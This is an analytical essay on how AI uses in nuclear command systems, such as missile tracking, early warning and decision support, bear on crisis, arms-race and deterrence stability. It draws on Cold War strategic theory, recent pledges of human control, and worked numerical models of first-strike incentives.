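# Crisis, arms-race and deterrence stability in assessments of AI in nuclear forces

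## Nuclear forces, the idea of stability and the places where AI enters

Strategic stability is, roughly, a relationship between armed rivals in which neither has good reason to start a nuclear war or to race the other in building weapons. American analysts worked out the idea in the 1950s, and governments have since used it to judge missiles, submarines, defences and treaties. It has also become a common standard for assessing artificial intelligence in nuclear forces. Writers who call some use of AI "stabilizing" or "destabilizing" may mean its effect on how strongly a state in a crisis is tempted to strike first (crisis stability), how much reason rivals have to enlarge their arsenals (arms-race stability), or how certain an attack is to bring retaliation (deterrence stability).

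Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which does not acknowledge its arsenal. Their forces differ enormously in size, but the same few concepts describe all of them.

### First strike, second strike and what survives

A first strike is a nuclear attack made before the opponent's, and a second strike is retaliation with whatever forces survive. Deterrence depends largely on the threat of a second strike, since a government that expects devastating retaliation has little to gain from going first. An attacker hoping to avoid retaliation must therefore target the weapons needed to carry it out and the command system used to order it. Strategists call this counterforce, in contrast with attacks on cities or industry.

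A force's survivability is the share of it that would remain usable after such an attack, and it matters more than the force's size. If 2 percent of 1,000 missiles survive, 20 are left for retaliation, the same number as if half of 40 survive.

Whether a state's nuclear weapons would survive an attack depends largely on where it keeps them. A silo is an underground launch tube with heavy concrete protection. Its position is known, so the attacker has to land a warhead close enough to break it. A missile on a truck has almost no armour and a near miss would wreck it, but the attacker has to know where the truck is when the warhead arrives. A submarine on patrol is even harder to find. Better sensors and faster analysis of their data particularly threaten the truck and the submarine, because both rely on concealment.

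A state that doubts its missile silos would survive an attack can adopt launch on warning, which means firing after its sensors report an attack but before the enemy warheads land. A long-range missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States. Detection and assessment use up much of that time, so a leader may have only minutes to decide. Launching on warning keeps the missiles from being destroyed in their silos, but a false report could lead the state to fire when no attack is under way. Pre-emption goes further, with the state striking first because it believes the opponent is about to attack.

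### The command system and six uses of AI

Warning, advice and orders pass through nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) describes the five NC3 functions listed in US doctrine. Force management involves assigning, training, deploying, maintaining and supplying the forces. Planning involves producing and revising the plans for using them. Situation monitoring involves gathering and assessing information about forces, possible targets and world events. Decision-making involves reviewing and consulting on whether to use the weapons. Force direction involves carrying out the decision, including any order to stop an operation or disable weapons.

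The doctrine assigns these functions to nuclear command and control (NC2), meaning the president's authority over the forces. It uses NC3 for the facilities, equipment, communications, procedures and people used to carry them out. Writing on AI often uses "NC3" for both. Shanahan notes that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, and far more conventional sensors and networks feed into them or could do so.

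AI could take over work inside this system, and it could also act on it from outside, through what an opponent builds. Six uses recur in the debate:

- Tracking: software could comb satellite images, radar returns and underwater sound for an opponent's mobile missiles and submarines.
- Warning: machine learning could help operators tell a real launch from a false alarm.
- Decision support: a program could summarise a fast-moving crisis for commanders and leaders and set out their options.
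- Missile defence: AI could help pick out warheads among decoys and assign interceptors to them.
- Uncrewed delivery: aircraft or underwater vehicles could carry nuclear weapons to their targets with no one aboard.
- Automated retaliation: a computer could order a launch if an attack had killed a country's leaders or cut them off.

### Where the idea of stability came from

The idea of stability began as a worry about surprise attack. Michael Gerson traces the history in the opening chapter of Colby and Gerson's *Strategic Stability* (2013), starting with two American books of 1946 that disagreed about what atomic bombs were for. Bernard Brodie saw them chiefly as a threat to cities, so he thought the ability to retaliate would prevent war. William Borden expected the two sides to attack each other's air bases, and thought a well-planned surprise attack on the other side's atomic forces could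 be decisive. By the early 1950s American officials feared such an attack, even though in 1953 the United States had 1,169 atomic weapons and the Soviet Union had 120.

The size of the American bomber force gave little reassurance because the bombers were so exposed to attack. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, led a study of their bases for the Air Force. In a war, the bombers would fly to overseas airfields within Soviet reach and park close together beside the fuel tanks. Wohlstetter calculated that 120 bombs of 40 kilotons each could destroy 75 to 85 percent of the B-47 bombers deployed there. Safer basing would take years. In the meantime, the United States relied on pre-emption, and President Eisenhower intended to have the bombers in the air as soon as there was notice of hostile Soviet action.

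This worry became a theory when analysts supposed that Soviet commanders with vulnerable forces would feel the same pressure. Gerson points out that there was little evidence for this. Analysts who knew American plans assumed that Soviet leaders would reason as Americans did, and historians still cannot check this because the Soviet archives are closed.

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the theory its classic form in 1958. His paper *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* dealt with two sides that each become more likely to attack as they come to think the other is more likely to attack. Schelling had trained as a macroeconomic modeller, and he borrowed from that field the question of whether a system returns to its earlier state after a disturbance or each side's alarm keeps increasing the other's. In a second paper, written that December, he applied this idea to weapons, writing that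 the balance is stable "when neither in striking first can destroy the other's ability to strike back".

Some implications of Schelling's scheme sound perverse. A weapon that can only kill people in cities counts as "good" because it gives nobody a reason to hurry, while one that can destroy the other side's missiles counts as "bad". The United States also benefits if the Soviet Union is confident that it could retaliate. Earlier writers had not all used "stability" this way. In 1955, a panel of scientists advising Eisenhower foresaw a time when either country could destroy the other no matter who struck first, which is very nearly Schelling's stable balance. The panel called it a period of "instability" and urged the government to delay it as long as possible.

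Schelling's usage prevailed. In the foreword to the same volume, he recalls how the argument shaped American forces, which came to rely on quick-launching Minuteman missiles in dispersed silos and on submarines carrying Polaris missiles. The argument was also behind the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, since a state with good defences might hope to strike first and then block the weakened retaliation.

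The principle began as an American theory about Soviet behaviour, and agreement with Moscow took longer. A conference on surprise attack in Geneva in late 1958 ended without result because the Americans wanted a technical discussion of inspection, while the Soviet delegation wanted to tie the subject to disarmament. In June 1990 Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev made the principle a shared aim, at least on paper, in a joint statement on strategic stability. The statement committed both countries to seek agreements that would improve the survivability of their forces and remove incentives for a nuclear first strike.

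### What is known about AI in nuclear forces in late 2026

Public information about AI in nuclear forces is patchy, and most of it concerns the United States. American early-warning systems already detect and track possible launches semi-automatically, and human operators interpret the results, as Agahi (2026) explains in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*. In 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce the number of false tracks. The software estimates from an object's speed, shape and altitude whether it is likely to be a missile. More recently, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for technology to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss.

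Accounts differ on how far states have brought AI into nuclear command. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. He also quotes testimony in slight tension with this, in which General Anthony Cotton of US Strategic Command told senators that the command "will use AI/ML to enable and accelerate decision-making" under human authority. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judged that nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, though work continued on some, such as NC3 cybersecurity. A few months later, in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball described the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as "racing" to integrate AI into their conventional systems and their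 nuclear command systems.

Differences in scope explain part of this gap. Kimball considers conventional and nuclear systems together, and the conventional side is not in dispute, since the Pentagon used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in its 2026 war with Iran. Scharre and Depp were ranking nuclear projects against the Pentagon's other AI work, and a project can rank low and still advance. But "no evidence of intent" and "racing" remain hard to reconcile for core nuclear systems, and outsiders know too little about Russian and Chinese systems to say which description fits them better.

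The boundary around that core may also matter less than it seems. Shanahan worries mainly about AI in neighbouring systems. An intelligence assessment written with a language model's help could reach a president in a crisis without anyone in the room knowing how it was produced.

Pledges of human control are better documented. On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects this and similar statements from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea. In a November 2025 white paper, China called for keeping all relevant weapons systems under human control. India's foreign secretary said in February 2026 that nuclear decisions would remain under human control. Russia wrote in its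 national report to the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that human judgment plays a decisive role in its nuclear forces. The Trump administration promised in May 2026 to keep a human "in the loop" in all cases.

These promises differ in scope. The American text covers "informing and executing" the president's decisions, and therefore also applies to the warning and advice that a president receives. The Biden–Xi sentence covers only the decision itself, so a government could comply with it even if software produced every assessment its leader read. The states also have not agreed on what the words mean. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) finds limited clarity about both national positions and terms such as "human control". Russia has opposed including "meaningful human control"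 in international agreements, arguing that international law does not define it.

The same governments have resisted a UN resolution on human control. On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. In the committee vote on the draft, 118 states supported it, 9 opposed it and 44 abstained, according to the United Nations. Six of the nine opponents have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) notes that no nuclear-weapon state voted in favour. Four of the six had already made pledges of their own, so the votes suggest that these states would rather promise human control in their own words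 than accept a rule from the Assembly. The votes are weak evidence that they want machines to launch missiles.

The latest appeal came at a UN conference on 4 December 2026, when the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control and warned about AI in command systems. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to Edith Lederer's Associated Press report *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (95.5 WSB, 2026).

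### One tracking system, described three ways

Human control would not settle every question about AI and stability, because some uses of AI affect stability long before anyone decides to launch. Suppose that state A builds an AI system that tracks its rival B's mobile missiles every day. A's defence minister calls the system stabilizing and argues that it strengthens A's deterrent, because B will be slower to start a war if it knows that A can find its missiles. B's chief of staff calls the system destabilizing, because in a crisis B might have to fire those missiles or lose them, and A would expect this and so have its own reason to strike first. B's treasury has to pay for more launchers and decoys in response, and perhaps a new class of submarine, some of which A will then want to match.

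Shanahan discusses this kind of tracking. He describes how B's weakened confidence in its ability to retaliate leads to stronger incentives for pre-emption. He puts both under "strategic stability" and leaves out the build-up. Asked whether A's system is stabilizing, the minister would say yes and the chief of staff would say no, and they could both have their facts right.

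## What each kind of stability means and where its limits lie

The minister and the chief of staff are using different meanings of "strategic stability". Acton (2013) lists three meanings in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* and credits them to Edward Warner, the US defence secretary's representative in the negotiations on New START, a treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces. In the narrowest sense, strategic stability means that states have no incentive to use nuclear weapons first or to build up their nuclear forces. More broadly, it can mean that nuclear-armed states are not fighting one another. In the broadest sense, it describes a region or a world in which states live in peace and harmony.

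The minister's claim about A's tracking system is about stability in the second sense, whether the two states will fight at all. B's chief of staff and treasury are worried about stability in the first sense. A single system could make war less likely to start but nuclear use more likely if war did start.

The broader meanings of stability are hard to use in judging a weapon because they cover conditions that many other things affect. A tariff or a disputed election, for example, can spoil harmonious relations without giving anyone a reason to launch a missile. *Stability by Any Other Name* (McDowell 2025) therefore uses the narrow sense as a manageable standard for comparing American and Russian official documents, and notes that it is close to the two countries' joint statement of 1990.

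### Fear as the motive

Acton's definitions are narrower still. Crisis stability means that neither side has, or thinks it has, a reason to use nuclear weapons first because it fears, rightly or wrongly, that the other is about to. Arms-race stability means that neither side has, or thinks it has, a reason to enlarge or improve its nuclear force because it fears, rightly or wrongly, that an opponent would gain a meaningful advantage by striking first in a crisis.

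Other definitions leave out the motive. A RAND paper, for example, defines crisis stability by either side's incentive to use nuclear weapons first. Under this definition, a plan to answer a conventional invasion with nuclear weapons is a source of crisis instability, whereas Acton would call it a different kind of danger. *Crisis Stability in the Twenty-First Century*, from CISSM, a security studies centre at the University of Maryland, uses a broader definition than either, which includes incentives to escalate.

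One of Acton's two reasons for distinguishing between motives for nuclear use is that different motives call for different remedies. A government that might strike out of fear needs forces and command systems that can survive an attack, better early warning and a reliable way to communicate with its opponent. A government that might use nuclear weapons because its army is losing needs a better army, or a neighbour that no longer seeks to overthrow it.

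The other reason is that reducing one danger may increase the other. Some American strategists want adversaries to worry about a disarming American strike because that worry may lead them to avoid war altogether. These strategists accept that the same worry could push an adversary to strike first if war came anyway. A's minister is making a version of this argument. A narrow definition of crisis stability lets the two sides argue about whether this trade-off is worth it, while a definition that covers every reason for nuclear use obscures the trade-off.

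Acton's definition refers only to fear of an opponent's *nuclear* first use. Conventional missiles can now threaten nuclear forces too, and Acton writes elsewhere in the same chapter that a full account of stability has to include them. A state about to lose its launchers to accurate conventional missiles faces much the same pressure to fire as one expecting nuclear warheads. It makes sense to read the definition as covering both, especially for AI tracking, which can guide either kind of weapon.

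### What calculations about forces leave out

First-strike stability is the part of crisis stability that depends only on the forces themselves, including the hardness of silos, the accuracy of missiles and the quality of defences. During the Cold War, analysts gave it most of their attention because they could calculate it. They simulated a nuclear exchange and checked whether each side did better by attacking or by waiting.

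Acton calls first-strike stability necessary but not sufficient for crisis stability. It is necessary because a real advantage in going first gives even calm leaders a reason to do so. But that advantage is dangerous only if something else has already brought the two sides close to war. Analysts often cite the exposed bombers of the 1950s as the clearest case of crisis instability, and Glasser (1986) reports in *Nuclear Pre-emption and Crisis Stability, 1985-1990* that one surprise test of the American bomber force failed to get a single aircraft into the air in time. Even so, this vulnerability did not lead to nuclear war.

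First-strike stability is not sufficient because leaders can be frightened into striking even when the forces give them no good reason to. Acton mentions emotion, pressure, bad advice, misperception and poor communication as possible causes. Davis (1989), an analyst at RAND, examined how this might happen in *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*. Davis wrote short scenarios that ended in a first strike, compared them with psychological research on bad decisions, and arranged the lines of reasoning in a tree. Most involved desperation or fatalism. A leader might conclude that total war was inevitable and close, or that the enemy was almost certain to attack if he did not attack first. Davis describes such a leader as feeling compelled to strike more than seeing an incentive to.

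Some of the mistakes are ordinary ones, such as ignoring unlikely events, talking oneself into one option by running down the others, and treating an opponent as simply malevolent. People also cling to a conclusion when new information contradicts it, which could be disastrous if a leader had wrongly decided that war had begun. Davis was somewhat reassured that political leaders seldom defer to technical military calculations and often ask for a range of advice. No one can test any of this directly, because no leader has had to decide whether to launch a nuclear first strike against a nuclear-armed enemy. The evidence comes from laboratory experiments and from other decisions, such as Japan's decision to attack Pearl Harbor.

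A crisis can also change what leaders believe about forces that looked adequate shortly before. In *Crisis Stability in Soviet-American Strategic Relations*, written in the late 1980s, Hermann writes that leaders may discover that important units are away for maintenance or that a plan does not suit the emergency. They may put their forces on alert as a precaution, and the opponent may mistake this for preparation to attack. Leaders also grow tired as the crisis continues, and the enemy may be feeding them false information.

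AI could therefore damage crisis stability without affecting first-strike stability. If a decision-support program wrongly persuaded a president that an attack was imminent, the president would be more likely to launch even though every missile was as safe from attack as before.

Sources use the terms for stability differently. Davis uses "first-strike stability" for the whole problem, including human reasoning, and "force-posture stability" for the part that exchange calculations capture. In a 2017 talk to physicists, Pollack treats "crisis stability" and "first-strike stability" as synonyms, and CISSM notes that American and Soviet experts generally did the same during the Cold War.

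### Why deterrence stability needs its own entry

Deterrence stability means that retaliation after any first strike remains certain enough and large enough to deter that strike. The usual definition of strategic stability includes only crisis stability and arms-race stability. Leaving out deterrence stability is understandable because Schelling's test of a stable balance seems sufficient on its own. If retaliation is certain, a leader has no obvious reason to attack.

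According to *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (Schelling, 1960), deterrence in ordinary times only requires that starting a war look worse to an enemy than having no war. In a crisis, a frightened enemy may think war is coming anyway, so striking first must also look worse to him than waiting to be hit.

Glasser gives a hypothetical exchange that shows the difference. If the United States strikes first, Soviet retaliation kills 50 million Americans; if the Soviet Union strikes first, 100 million Americans die. No political aim is worth 50 million deaths, so an American president who believes that peace is still possible will not attack, and deterrence is working. A president who is certain that the Soviet Union is about to launch its missiles must choose between 50 million deaths and 100 million, and so has a reason to strike first, even though Soviet retaliation is as certain and terrible as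 before.

*A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) calls first-strike stability "a more relevant and demanding criterion than deterrence". A force that meets the criterion for deterrence can still fail the one for first-strike stability, which the paper assesses by comparing the cost of striking first with the cost of waiting and risking an enemy first strike.

Conversely, a crisis can be stable even when deterrence is weak. If two rivals each had one small nuclear weapon on a submarine that nobody could find, neither would gain by firing first, because the other's weapon would survive. Neither would therefore have a reason to hurry for fear of a first strike. But one small weapon might not deter a ruthless government that wanted a war for other reasons.

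How much retaliation is enough depends on what the attacker is willing to lose. Glasser quotes Defense Secretary Harold Brown on the standard the United States set for itself during the Cold War, which was the capacity to destroy at least 200 major Soviet cities, with about a third of the Soviet population and 65 percent of its industry. A smaller nuclear power might deter with far less. For AI, the "certain enough" half of the definition will usually matter more, because better tracking makes an attacker less sure that a hidden force would survive.

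Writers use "deterrence stability" in different senses, so readers who meet it elsewhere should check which one is meant. In the foreword to Colby and Gerson, Schelling recalls that analysts of his generation usually called the whole subject "stability of deterrence". Acton suggests "deterrence stability" as a more modest replacement for "strategic stability". Hermann notes that writers often treat crisis stability as a special case of deterrence stability, in which deterrence holds during a crisis. McDowell covers deterrence stability under the term "first-strike stability", which in that account is largely about a state's technical ability to retaliate. Davis complained in 1989 that people called the systems they liked stabilizing and the ones they disliked destabilizing, "with no concrete sense of what the words mean".

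### From minutes to years

Acton argues that crisis instability and arms-race instability are one phenomenon. In both, a state fears that an opponent could gain by striking first and changes its own forces in response. They differ in how long the response takes.

| Time needed | What a fearful state can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds to days | Use nuclear weapons | None so far, though American and Soviet war plans included pre-emption |
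| Hours to days | Raise the alert level and disperse forces | China in October 1969, during its border crisis with the Soviet Union |
| Months to years | Deploy or move existing weapons | Soviet missiles sent to Cuba in 1962 |
| Years | Build more weapons or develop new ones | The Soviet build-up of long-range forces after 1962 |

Acton defines strategic stability broadly, as a relationship in which neither side has, or thinks it has, a reason to change its force posture because the other might use nuclear weapons first in a crisis. "Posture" here includes how a state arms, bases and alerts its forces, as well as whether it fires them.

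The best evidence for a common cause is Soviet behaviour in 1962. Nikita Khrushchev had been content with a limited long-range force. Early that year he learned that the United States had studied a first-strike plan during the previous summer's Berlin crisis. Acton thinks this helped prompt him to send existing missiles to Cuba, and that worry about survivability was important in his decision to build many more long-range weapons. If so, fear of a first strike contributed to both the quick deployment and the slower build-up. But Acton claims only that fear was part of the explanation. The Soviet Union kept building through the 1970s, long after it could be sure of retaliating, so fear of a first strike cannot account for the whole build-up.

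Even if Acton is right that the two kinds of instability have a common cause, merging them would hide how building new forces often reduces the pressure to fire early in a crisis. Suppose B answers A's tracking system by building submarines. B is enlarging its force out of fear, which is arms-race instability by definition, and the building takes ten years and alarms A. Once the submarines are at sea, though, B has less reason to fire early in a crisis. A single verdict of "unstable" would cover the ten years of building but leave out the calmer period that the submarines made possible. Acton credits survivable forces, including submarines, with doing more than anything else to keep Cold War crises stable.

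A treaty that slowed an arms race could also reduce first-strike stability if it left each side with a smaller, more vulnerable force. Kent and colleagues found that merely cutting American and Soviet offensive forces would do little for first-strike stability and might reduce it, because the types of weapon and their basing mattered more than the totals.

Even intermediate steps, such as dispersing mobile missiles, have mixed effects. Dispersal makes the missiles harder to destroy, which eases the pressure to use them. But it may also look like preparation for war, and Acton warns that it can raise the chance of an accidental or unauthorized launch, particularly if leaders hand launch authority to local commanders.

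There is also much less evidence towards the top of the table. States have put forces on alert, moved missiles and built new ones because they felt vulnerable, and historians can study what happened. No state has used nuclear weapons for that reason. Claims about pre-emption rest on war plans, near misses and models, and evidence about build-ups cannot simply substitute for evidence about pre-emption. It seems best to accept that crisis and arms-race instability have a common cause but keep separate terms for them. An AI system that exposes an opponent's forces will probably affect both kinds of stability, but there is no reason to expect the effects to be equal.

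### Hard cases

Suppose B's radar falsely shows incoming missiles, and B's leader launches because B's silos could not survive a real attack. This is accidental use, which covers both nuclear use that no authorized leader intended and use ordered on false information. It resembles crisis instability because a frightened leader has fired first. But the leader believes he is retaliating against an attack that has already begun, and the false alarm could come when there is no crisis.

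Schelling's 1960 article ties accidental war more closely to crisis stability. He argued that "accidents do not cause war" and that decisions do. A false alarm is dangerous mainly because there is an advantage in acting before it can be checked. The US Navy's chief, Admiral Arleigh Burke, had described the dilemma a year earlier in a memo that Gerson quotes in the Colby and Gerson volume. If leaders waited, they might lose their missiles, but if they launched on false information, they would start a devastating war. Burke favored missile submarines, which did not have to launch quickly. He was competing with the Air Force for money, but his reasoning is sound. Schelling even thought that keeping bombers in the air might cause more accidents yet make accidental war less likely, because a country with part of its force safe could take time to find out what had happened. Pauly and McDermott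 (2023), in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, likewise find that leaders still have choices even when the risk comes from an accident.

Other accidents, such as a crew launching without permission or a fault firing a missile, have little to do with crisis stability because no leader weighs whether to strike. *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses* (Kent and Thaler, 1990) treats such launches as a separate problem and concludes that modest missile defences could stop them without becoming strong enough to undermine first-strike stability. Glasser also separates accidental war from crisis instability but notes that the two overlap, because a pre-emptive strike is a deliberate act of policy that may rest on a false belief that the enemy is about to attack.

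Accidental use therefore fits none of the three kinds neatly, and the risk of it can rise even as stability improves. Launch on warning strengthens deterrence stability because, as Pollack notes, it should discourage an attacker, but it also raises the risk of accidental use. Anyone assessing an AI warning system has to track that risk separately, because software that prevents false alarms lowers it without making missiles any safer from attack.

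The definitions differ on whether a deliberate limited strike, in which a country losing a conventional war explodes one nuclear weapon to make its enemy stop, is a failure of crisis stability. Under the RAND wording it is, because the country had an incentive to go first. Under Acton's it is not, provided the country acted because it was losing and not because it feared an enemy strike. Elbridge Colby, in his chapter of the Colby and Gerson volume, goes further and defines strategic stability so that it permits nuclear use to defend vital interests in extreme circumstances. He worries that conventional war would look safer if nobody could ever sensibly use nuclear weapons first.

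Acton's classification works best for the first explosion and may not hold for long afterwards. Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, recounts a memo that Schelling sent to President Kennedy during the 1961 Berlin crisis, recommending that any nuclear use serve as a demonstration and a form of bargaining. Paul Nitze, a senior defence official, objected that if the Americans used three weapons, the Soviets might use six and the Americans then twelve, until somebody decided that the point was to get in a first strike. By then, each side would be acting out of fear of the other's next move, which is crisis instability on anyone's definition. A frightened state might also begin with a limited strike. Acton thinks this is more likely than an attempt to destroy the enemy's whole arsenal, which few states could attempt against the United States. Whether a strike results from crisis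 instability depends on why the leader fired, and the size of the strike is a poor guide to that.

A build-up for prestige falls outside all three kinds of stability, at least at first. Suppose a government doubles its missile force because it wants to look like a great power. It does not fear a disadvantage in a crisis, so its decision is not arms-race instability in Acton's sense. But if a neighbour that does not know the motive sees the new missiles as a threat and builds more of its own, that response is arms-race instability, and the first government may soon be building out of fear too. If the new missiles are accurate enough to threaten the neighbour's silos, they also reduce crisis stability, regardless of why the government built them.

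Stability is hard to assess when it is defined by motive, because outsiders often cannot tell why a government ordered its missiles, even if they can count them. Acton thinks worry about survivability may be important in China's build-up, but says there is too little information to judge firmly how much bureaucratic interests matter by comparison.

The last case is a race for better AI in which neither side adds a warhead or a launcher. If companies in two countries are competing to build the best commercial models, the race falls under none of the three kinds of stability, though it may worsen relations. A race between the two militaries to find each other's mobile missiles is different, because Acton's definition of arms-race stability includes improvements in quality. Software that makes existing missiles better at destroying their targets could therefore count, if a state built it for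 fear of a disadvantage in a crisis. A faster planning system for nuclear commanders is a less clear case, since it improves the command of the force but not the weapons. It is reasonable to include it, because a force is of little use if nobody can direct it.

Arms-control inspectors counting launchers would find nothing new in such a race, even if it left one side's missiles far easier to destroy.

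## A worked model of one AI capability and three kinds of stability

Better tracking software changes how much each side would suffer by striking first and by being struck first, even if neither side adds launchers. In the late 1980s, analysts at RAND used those two quantities to build a measure of first-strike stability. A simplified version of their arithmetic shows how one AI capability can change crisis stability, arms-race stability and deterrence stability by different amounts.

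### The RAND index

The RAND analysts first had to decide what a nuclear war costs a country. They took the damage that a side suffers and added a smaller penalty for the damage it fails to inflict:

cost = D(self) + λ × (1 − D(opponent))

D is the share of what a country values, including its people, war industry and leadership, that is destroyed. The weight λ (lambda), which the analysts set at 0.3, is how much a side minds leaving its opponent undamaged. If each side loses 70 percent of what it values, each side's cost is 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.30, or 0.79.

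They worked out this cost twice for each side, once for striking first (C₁) and once for being struck first (C₂). They then combined the four results, with a prime marking the opponent's costs:

index = (C₁ / C₂) × (C₁′ / C₂′)

If neither side gains anything by going first, both ratios and the index are 1. If either side could strike first without losing anything, the index is 0. The analysts used the index to compare one pair of forces with another and did not treat any particular value as safe.

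Kent and Thaler used this method to test the claim that nationwide missile defences would make the Soviet-American balance more stable. They found that first-strike stability was already robust and that such defences would generally erode it, which had been the worry behind the 1972 treaty limiting them. Stability fell most when both sides had moderate defences. The index recovered when only one side had very strong defences, because that side would suffer little whether it struck first or second, and the other would be devastated either way. But the defended country could then attack without fearing retaliation. A good score is therefore compatible with a complete failure of deterrence. The index also does not cover arms racing.

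### Canavan's version

At Los Alamos National Laboratory, Canavan (2001), in *Analysis of Decisions in Multilateral Engagements*, kept the same index but calculated the costs directly from numbers of warheads:

C₁ = [1 − e^(−kS′) + L·e^(−k′F)] / (1 + L)

C₂ = [1 − e^(−kF′) + L·e^(−k′S)] / (1 + L)

Symbols without a prime refer to the side whose cost the equation gives, and symbols with a prime refer to its opponent. F is the number of warheads a side aims at valuable targets, such as ports and airfields, when it strikes first, and S is the number it can still send when it strikes second. The constant k is 1 divided by the number of valuable targets each side has, which Canavan puts at about 1,000. L corresponds to RAND's λ, and dividing by 1 + L keeps every cost between 0 and 1.

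The expression 1 − e^(−kS′) is the share of a side's own targets that the opponent's retaliation destroys. With 1,000 targets, 500 warheads destroy 39 percent and 1,000 warheads destroy 63 percent, so each extra warhead destroys fewer targets than the one before. The expression e^(−k′F) is the share of the opponent's targets left standing.

The model accounts for vulnerability in S′, which counts only the opponent's surviving warheads. The attacker must divide its warheads between the opponent's missiles and the valuable targets, and Canavan assumes that it chooses the split with the lowest C₁. In one example, an attacker with L at 0.6 sends about a quarter of its warheads against missiles. With L at 0.3, the share rises to 37 percent, because an attacker less interested in hurting the other side puts more effort into protecting itself.

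Canavan then gave each side 500 missiles that were vulnerable to attack and 250 that were not, and added warheads to the vulnerable ones. This gave both sides more to gain by striking first. With three warheads on each vulnerable missile, C₁/C₂ had dropped to about 0.6 for both sides and the index to about 0.4.

Canavan nevertheless doubted that a ratio was the right measure. Nobody plans to strike second, Canavan argued, so a leader considering an attack should compare C₁ with the cost of doing nothing, and has no reason to attack if C₁ is higher. That comparison is close to a test of deterrence. But in Canavan's own game, a side that expects an attack compares C₁ with C₂, and may strike even though both sides would be better off if neither did.

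### A tracking system in numbers

The following model is a made-up illustration, much cruder than either of these. State A has an AI system that tracks state B's mobile missiles, and A must decide whether to strike first or wait.

If A waits, it suffers damage D₂ if B attacks and none otherwise. A assigns probability q to an attack by B, so its expected damage from waiting is q × D₂. If A strikes first, it suffers damage D₁ from B's retaliation. A therefore expects less damage from striking first only when q is greater than D₁/D₂, which is A's strike threshold. The value of q would change with the quality of warning, and D₁ would change with doubt about whether B's order to retaliate would get through.

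Ellsberg, then an economist at RAND, called this threshold the "critical risk" in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960). He pointed out that an American force too exposed to survive an attack would lower the Soviet threshold. Soviet leaders might then see a strike as a rational response to the ambiguous signals that any warning system occasionally produces.

Suppose B has 300 mobile launchers with one warhead each, and A can find and destroy a share d of them before they fire. Each warhead that reaches A destroys 1 percent of what remains of the country, so n warheads destroy 1 − 0.99ⁿ of it. If B strikes first, all 300 arrive and D₂ is 95 percent. B wants 240 launchers to survive any attack, the number it would have left against a poor tracking system.

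| Share of launchers A destroys (d) | Launchers that survive | Damage to A from retaliation (D₁) | A's strike threshold (D₁/D₂) | Launchers B needs to keep 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 240 | 91% | 96% | 300 |
| 0.8 | 60 | 45% | 48% | 1,200 |
| 0.95 | 15 | 14% | 15% | 4,800 |

When d rises from 0.2 to 0.8, deterrence still holds, because retaliation would destroy 45 percent of A, far more than a government could hope to gain from an unprovoked attack. But the strike threshold halves. Striking first now makes sense for A if it thinks B is about as likely as not to attack, whereas before it had to be almost certain. B also needs four times as many launchers to retaliate as strongly as before.

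If A can find and destroy 95% of B's launchers, a one-in-seven chance of attack is enough for A to prefer striking first, and B needs 16 times its original force. The model does not show whether any real AI system could find and destroy that many launchers.

The pressure to build also begins sooner than the pressure to strike. If A can destroy half the launchers, its threshold for striking first is still an 82 percent chance of being attacked, but B already needs 480 launchers, an increase of 60 percent.

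Because D₂ is the same in all three cases, A's threshold falls in proportion to the damage from retaliation. Crisis stability and deterrence stability therefore fall together in these cases, but they can diverge when the size of B's force changes. If B has only 60 launchers and A cannot find any of them, retaliation does 45 percent damage, the same as when A destroys 240 launchers out of 300. But a first strike by B would also do only 45 percent damage, so A gains nothing by going first and its threshold is 100 percent. If B adds 240 launchers that A can easily find, B's retaliation is no stronger, but A's threshold drops to 48 percent.

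Ellsberg's main example works the same way. He considered a proposal to put American missiles at fixed, unprotected sites in Europe. A well-planned Soviet attack would destroy most of them, so they would add little to American retaliation, but they could do great harm in an American first strike. The Soviet Union would therefore prefer to strike even if it were less certain of an American attack, and the United States would also have more to gain by going first.

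The table does not show the point at which deterrence fails, because the model assumes that A loses nothing if there is no nuclear war. Suppose instead that A is losing a conventional war, that a nuclear strike would prevent defeat, and that A thinks defeat would be as bad as losing 20 percent of the country. In Ellsberg's formula, the threshold then becomes (D₁ − 0.20)/(D₂ − 0.20). When d is 0.8, the threshold falls from 48 to 34 percent. When d is 0.95, retaliation would do only 14 percent damage, which A would consider less bad than defeat, so A would prefer to strike even if it were certain that B would never attack.

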